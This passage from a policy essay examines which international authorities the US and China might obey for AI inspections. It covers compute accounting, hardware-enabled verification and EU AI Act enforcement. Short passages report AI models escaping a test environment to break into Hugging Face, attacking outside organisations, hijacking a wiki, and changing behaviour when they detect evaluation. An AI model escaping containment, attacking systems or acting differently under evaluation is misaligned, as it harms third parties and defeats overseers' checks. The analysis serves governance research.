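The power to retaliate mattered in trade disputes. The WTO allowed Antigua to retaliate by about $21 million a year, an amount the United States could easily ignore. The United States agreed compensation with the European Union and several other members affected by its gambling rules, but it never reached a settlement with Antigua. In the later steel dispute, the European Union and others retaliated in 2018, before the ruling, but the tariffs stayed. By then the American government cared more about protecting steel than about the lost exports, and it did not want foreign judges deciding what counted as a security threat.

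The stakes seem to matter most, and governments refuse most firmly when security is involved. But even when the stakes are low, a government may not comply with a ruling it consented to, because it may not control the officials who have to carry it out. In 2004 the International Court of Justice found that American officials had not told 51 Mexicans, who were later sentenced to death, that they could contact their consulate, and it ordered a review of their cases. President Bush told state courts to comply. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that he had no power to do so, and Texas executed one of the men that summer.

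Reciprocity helps explain the nuclear inspections and the long record of compliance with rulings at the WTO, where the United States has won many cases, including against China. China had no similar incentive to comply with the 2016 South China Sea ruling, because it had never wanted to sue anyone over those waters. Reciprocity also explains why the great powers accepted missile inspections more easily than a court. An inspector sent by a rival reports facts to that rival, and the inspected government can still dispute what they mean, whereas a court decides who is right.

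### Leaving

Governments can often withdraw from a commitment instead of disobeying it, and several great powers have been doing so. In January 2026 the United States left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement, and Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 other international organisations and treaties, including the UN's climate convention. The United States had already announced that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026. American consent can closely follow elections. The United States joined the Paris agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026, each time because of a decision by a new or outgoing president.

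The list of 66 did not include the IAEA or the OPCW. The Trump administration was using the IAEA's findings against Iran, so it had a reason to stay in the agency. It has been less willing to pay for the OPCW. Staffing also limits what it could agree to next. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, cuts at the State Department and other agencies have left fewer people able to negotiate or run a treaty like New START.

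Russia's recent exits bear more directly on inspection. In October 2025 it ended an agreement under which it and the United States were each to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, though it had stopped carrying this out in 2016. A month earlier it had renounced the European convention against torture, whose inspectors can visit any prison in a member state without the government's permission. Russia said it left because the Council of Europe had blocked the election of a Russian to the committee that runs the visits. This familiar complaint about having no voice was true but incomplete. The Council had expelled Russia for invading Ukraine, and a government holding thousands of Ukrainians had an obvious reason to avoid prison visits by foreigners.

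China has withdrawn from very few commitments, partly because it had accepted few that constrained its forces. It has preferred to build bodies that need new consent for each dispute. In 2025 it launched the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong, which can mediate only if both states agree and cannot rule against either.

China, Russia and the United States now defend consent as a principle. Their joint statement at Shenzhen called state consent and the immunity of officials "of paramount importance" and warned the International Criminal Court and "other similar bodies" not to abuse their jurisdiction (Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026)). None of the three belongs to that court, which is seeking Putin's arrest, and the principle they signed protects a state from courts it never joined. Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace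 declaration* (2026) points out that American forces had seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, that January and taken him to New York for trial, where he was claiming immunity as a head of state. The three governments offered less on keeping agreements already made, and Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply even with the declaration itself.

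## Which kind of authority would the leading AI states be likely to obey?

An international limit on advanced AI would mostly have to restrain the United States and China, and both can veto anything the Security Council tries to order. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites 2025 data from the research group Epoch AI that put about three-quarters of the world's measured AI computing power in the United States and about 15% in China. Epoch's list is incomplete and counts chips by location, not owner, but the gap between these two countries and everyone else is so wide that better data would hardly close it. American companies also make the strongest models, while Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, whose *weights* (the learned numbers that make a model work) anyone can download.

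| Place | Main role in AI | Could the Council order inspection there? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Strongest models, most computing power, chip design | No, it has a veto |
| China | Best downloadable models, second in computing power, its own chips | No, it has a veto |
| Britain, France, Russia | Some research laboratories, much less computing power | No, they have vetoes |
| Taiwan | Makes most of the world's advanced AI chips | Unclear, since it is not a UN member |
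| South Korea | Memory chips | Yes, in law |
| Japan, Netherlands | Machines and materials for making chips | Yes, in law |
| India | Engineers, a huge market, new data centres | Yes, in law |
| Israel | Chip design | Yes, in law |
| United Arab Emirates | Large data centres that use American chips | Yes, in law |

The Council's practical reach is smaller than the table suggests. The United States would probably veto an order against Israel, Japan or South Korea, and it has reason to protect the Emirates, where American companies have a stake in the largest data centres. India relied on Soviet vetoes in 1961 and 1971. An order to "all states" would also start an argument about Taiwan, whose seat at the UN went to Beijing in 1971. The IAEA avoids this problem by inspecting Taiwan's reactors under an arrangement that includes the United States.

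### What governments say they would accept

On 23 September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

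These positions are compatible because the American government was offering to use AI for inspections while refusing to let an international body control AI. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. The United States rejected a draft inspection agreement in 2001, partly to protect its companies' secrets and its defensive research. Software that looked for suspicious patterns in data might catch some violations without sending foreign inspectors into American laboratories. Trump did not explain how the system would work or who would run it.

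The United States has also opposed bodies much weaker than an inspectorate. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed without a vote to create a scientific panel of 40 experts to write reports on AI, excluding its military uses. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 states were in favour and only the United States and Paraguay were against. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did China and Russia. Support for an expert panel is little evidence of whether a government would admit inspectors, but the American vote against it is a fairly clear sign that Washington disapproves of the UN's role.

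China presents itself as the UN's defender. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it said that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or political system. In September 2025 Xi Jinping put sovereign equality first among his principles for global governance. Two months earlier his premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai. China has described the organisation mainly as a way to share technology and help poorer countries catch up, and has not offered to let the organisation's staff into Chinese data centres.

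Talks between Washington and Beijing have not led to any inspections either. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither government can check whether the other keeps this promise. The Shenzhen declaration defends state consent, a principle that a government could more easily use to refuse inspectors than to admit them.

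China's conduct has sometimes been more encouraging, as when it let American inspectors in because refusing would have put its companies' trade at risk. American officials visit foreign companies to check that sensitive American goods are where the buyer said they would be, and in China they need the commerce ministry's agreement. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced that if a foreign government held up a check for 60 days, the department would restrict trade with the company concerned, and that it might blacklist the company after another 60 days. By December the Chinese ministry had allowed enough visits for the department to take about two dozen Chinese companies off its restricted list. These were short visits to private buyers, and the officials did not ask to see military laboratories.

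### What an AI inspector would need to see

Suppose a treaty forbids training a model with more than 10²⁷ operations, and inspectors want to know whether a cluster of 100,000 chips has been used to do so. If each chip averages 10¹⁵ operations a second, a run of that size takes 10¹² chip-seconds, or about 278 million chip-hours, and the cluster could finish it in 116 days. The cluster has 876 million chip-hours available in a year, so to rule out such a run, its operator would have to show how it used at least 598 million of them, or 68%.

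The task gets harder as a country adds chips. With ten such clusters working together, the total rises to 8.76 billion chip-hours, but the unexplained part must still stay below 278 million, so the operators would have to account for almost 97% of those hours.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this kind of bookkeeping "compute accounting". It fails if the operator has chips that the inspectors do not know about. They would therefore track chips from the factory, because few companies make them and a secret data centre may be hard to spot. Inspectors could start almost immediately by counting the chips in each declared data centre and installing cameras to check that none leave.

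A newer chip might report its own location. Servers around the world would send it a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that takes *t* seconds puts the chip within a distance of

*d* = *ct*/2

where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look further off. The weak point is the secret key with which the chip identifies itself, because anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

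Smuggling cases show how much these methods would have to detect. Gomes cites an American case against a network that moved at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips in about seven months. At roughly $30,000 each, that is some 5,000 chips, which is far too few for the cluster in the example, though twenty such networks could supply it.

Accounting also fails if the operator lies about what its known chips were doing. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust and check that the results match. They could compare the declared work with the electricity the chips used, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would be enough against a government determined to cheat. Another option is to limit how much data can pass in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips, since training a large model across many groups needs far more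 capacity than sending text answers. Inspectors could check this limit by examining the cables, without reading any code.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, based on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. Three use technology: security features inside chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power. The other three rely on people, and they are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence by itself. For now, the methods that rely on people are closest to ready, and a determined state could probably get around the technical ones.

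| Method | What it could expose | Whom the inspected state must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site, with cameras | The size and layout of the data centre | The inspectors |
| Limits on data between groups of chips | Little beyond the layout | The inspectors who check the cables |
| Power sensors, with samples run again | Patterns of use, and some code and data | Whoever guards the shared data centre |
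| Taps on the network | Data passing between chips, including parts of the model | The makers of the tap |
| Security features in chips | Potentially everything the chip does | The chip's designers and manufacturers |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Anything the staff know | The interviewers, and its own staff |

An inspector who copied an AI model's weights would have the model, a danger that did not arise when inspectors counted warheads. The older trade-off between transparency and security also remains. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and others in which rival powers deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to disable each other's AI infrastructure. A government that took that threat seriously would hesitate to show a rival how its data centres get their power and cooling.

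Some methods reduce the need for trust. A checking device can examine the code and weights inside sealed hardware and tell inspectors only whether the operator has kept the rule. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, ask how rivals could trust such a device, since its designer could leave a backdoor. They suggest putting two processors in each unit, one made by each bloc, and shutting the unit down if their answers differ. Each bloc would then need to trust only its own processor and the casing around both. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several casings from different makers. They think this duplication might raise the cost of security from about 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

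An international body would also test a random sample of finished units. If the testers pick a fraction *p* of them and a cheat has altered *n*, the chance that they pick at least one altered unit is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If inspectors tested one unit in a thousand, a cheat who altered 1,000 units would have a 63% chance of having at least one examined, and a cheat who altered 3,000 would have a 95% chance. This is good protection against large-scale cheating. But a thief who wants to copy one model may need only one altered unit, which would almost certainly not be tested.

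Some versions of these guarantees could go beyond inspection by stopping a chip from running work that breaks the rules, or by switching it off when a licence expires. A government might accept a device that reports on its chips but refuse one that a foreign body could use to disable them.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, and that even access to the weights and training records does not solve this. An agreement that limits the size of training runs would therefore be much easier to verify than one that requires models to be safe.

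### Who could refuse to open the cluster?

Suppose that another government asks to check the 100,000-chip cluster.

The United States or China would veto a Security Council order to inspect an AI cluster on its own territory. The Council could order an inspection of a cluster in the United Arab Emirates, but it would first have to find that an AI project threatened the peace. Refusing the order would breach the UN Charter and might bring sanctions, so the Emirates would probably ask the United States beforehand to veto it. If the order passed anyway, cooperation would depend on fear and the hope of ending the pressure. In Iraq, these motives got inspectors into sites much more reliably than they got them files, which are mostly what inspectors at an AI cluster would need.

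A treaty agency could request inspections only from its members. Any government could stay out, and in the United States a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. A member that refused an inspection would attract suspicion and might lose the benefits of the treaty. That loss could be large if membership gave access to advanced chips, as in the "Chips for Peace" plan that Hatz describes, which would restrict supplies to countries outside the agreement. But the United States and China would probably demand an exemption for military sites, as the nuclear powers did. The same chips can switch between training civilian and military models, so a broad exemption would leave very little to inspect.

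Under reciprocal inspection, American and Chinese officials would visit each other's computing clusters. Either side could refuse at any time, but would then lose access to the other's chips. The prospect of a similar loss was enough to keep American and Russian missile inspections going for nine years. The arrangement would work less well if one side had much more to show. On Epoch's figures, the United States has about five times China's computing power, and China could argue, as it has in nuclear arms talks, that the larger side should move first. The American government might object that it would be revealing the leader's methods to learn the runner-up's.

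The remaining possibility is to make inspection a condition of selling in a large market, as the European Union is now trying to do. A company could refuse inspection by giving up its customers there, and its home government could forbid it to comply.

### The European Union's new powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that offer *general-purpose* models, which can do many kinds of task. Providers of the most advanced models must also reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual sales, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

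*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model when a company's answers are not enough or when it is investigating a risk to the whole Union. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* lets the Office demand access to the model's weights, the computers that host it and anything the company's own employees can reach. In urgent cases the Commission may keep a model off the market before it has finished investigating. On paper, the Commission can demand more of AI companies than the IAEA can of most governments.

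The United States did not negotiate these rules, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a vote on them. The companies accepted the EU's authority by doing business there, which is a kind of general consent. They get several protections that Iraq lacked. The Commission must give its reasons for demanding access. A company has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, can object that an outside expert is not independent, and can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. Companies will worry, though, about the Commission's power to make them switch off the logs that would record what its evaluators do. The rule is meant to stop a company from watching the test and adapting to it, but the company then has to trust that nobody is copying its secrets.

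OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for complying with the AI Act, but they responded differently when European officials wanted to examine models that could find and exploit software flaws. LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, reports that in May 2026 OpenAI offered access to its latest model, while talks with Anthropic had not led to access to Claude Mythos. The Commission's spokesman said the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once its powers began in August.

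Anthropic granted access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at about the start of the summer. ENISA began testing only in September and did not have the newest version, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. The timing resembles Iran's in 2003, when Iran granted access because it might later be compelled to, though nobody could compel it yet. But Anthropic also had European customers to consider, and the delay after it granted access may not have been its fault.

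The first serious test came after accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had attacked three outside organisations during testing. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that in August the Commission sent questions to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. OpenAI and Anthropic had given the AI Office documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

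Both companies replied. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that on 6 December the Commission was still assessing the answers and might open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information". It has therefore not tested whether either company would hand over its weights.

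OpenAI also filed a report about its own agents, which had taken over a disused German wiki and written roughly 18,000 posts there. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, this happened in the spring and OpenAI confirmed it publicly on 5 September. The Commission would not say when it received the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met its duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay". Independent researchers found the wiki, just as parties other than the inspectors discovered most of the nuclear violations that the IAEA's Board confirmed.

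The Act exempts research, and its duties on advanced models begin only when a company puts a model on the market, which leaves a gap where an inspector of training clusters would most need authority. OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one it had never released. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks, but lawyers have questioned this. The Act also excludes models used only for military purposes, and a government project in Texas or Inner Mongolia could ignore the EU completely.

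The AI Office is also small. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the number working on safety at 40. The Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). This preference is consistent with the Chayeses' view of compliance, but the Office also has little choice with so few staff.

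The American government is a bigger threat to the EU's authority. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. CEPS (2026), a research institute in Brussels, complained in June that ENISA had spent weeks asking a private American company for access, and that the shutdown of another Anthropic model, Fable 5, had shown that Washington could cut Europe off overnight. A company can weigh a European fine against its European sales, but it cannot easily disobey its own government.

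The EU's experience so far shows that American AI companies will answer questions from a foreign regulator whose rules they did not write, at least when answering takes little effort and the market is valuable. This is a better record than Iraq's and roughly what one would expect of self-interested companies. Their cooperation is little evidence of whether they regard the EU's authority as legitimate.

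| Source of authority | Who could refuse | Cost of refusing | What would sustain cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council order | Permanent members, and states they protect | Almost none for them; sanctions or worse for others | Fear, and a credible end to the pressure |
| Treaty agency | Any state, by staying out or leaving | Suspicion and lost benefits | Routine, equal rules, access to chips |
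| Reciprocal inspection | Either side, at any time | Losing sight of the other side's chips | A continuing wish to see them |
| Market access | A company that gives up the market, or its home government | Fines and lost sales, or a trade dispute | Profit, and a regulator that uses its powers |

### The case for the Security Council

The Council can act quickly, as it did when it adopted Resolution 1373, on terrorist financing, seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate and over four years to come into force, and several generations of AI models could appear in that time. Baker and colleagues cite the response to September 11 as evidence that a large enough shock can make even rivals cooperate quickly. An AI disaster might prompt similar cooperation.

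The Council can also bind governments that refuse to sign a treaty. A treaty among the main AI powers would achieve less if one small country offered its data centres to anyone trying to escape the rules, but a Council order would cover that country too.

The 2001 order is a weak precedent for AI because the permanent members already wanted to do what it required, and it did not let anyone into their facilities. With AI, the states whose resistance matters most would be writing the order. The Council can also adopt an order quickly without states complying quickly, as the late reports under Resolution 1540 showed. An AI limit would need frequent revision, because better methods let developers do more with the same number of operations. Any permanent member could block a revision, so even a clear order could soon become useless.

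### The case for consent

Inspectors will not get into American or Chinese government clusters without consent. Negotiation would also let each side design procedures that protect its secrets. The technical proposals depend on this because neither side would install a device that only the other had built.

The history of nuclear control supports the same conclusion. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear work. Boudreaux and co-authors, as reported by Hatz, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They also conclude that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the two powers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. They think a similar bargain on AI is unlikely until the major powers share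 an understanding of what a stable balance would be.

This is also the main objection to relying on consent, because neither government now offers it. If they did agree, they might choose a rule that changed little, as Downs and colleagues would predict, and they could later withdraw from the agreement. Three months' notice, as in the NPT, gives other countries some warning when a bomb takes years to build, but a state with four of the clusters in the example could complete the forbidden training run in 29 days.

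The right to withdraw at short notice matters less if inspections are reciprocal, since the other side can respond as soon as the visits stop. The United States and China therefore seem most likely to obey reciprocal inspection, provided that each comes to fear the other's AI, or an accident with it, more than it values its own secrecy. Fear of accidents would help most, because it would give the leading country almost as much reason to want inspection as the country behind it. Both governments could start by counting chips and checking cables, which would reveal little, and add the more intrusive devices once they had built and tested them together.

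Other countries would still need a reason to accept rules made by the United States and China. India and much of the Non-Aligned Movement would see a joint order through the Council as a repeat of the NPT, with two privileged members instead of five. An offer of chips might meet less resistance. In November 2025 the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips to the Emirati company G42, on condition that it met strict security and reporting requirements. India would be harder to persuade, though its nuclear trade deal suggests that a good enough offer could work.
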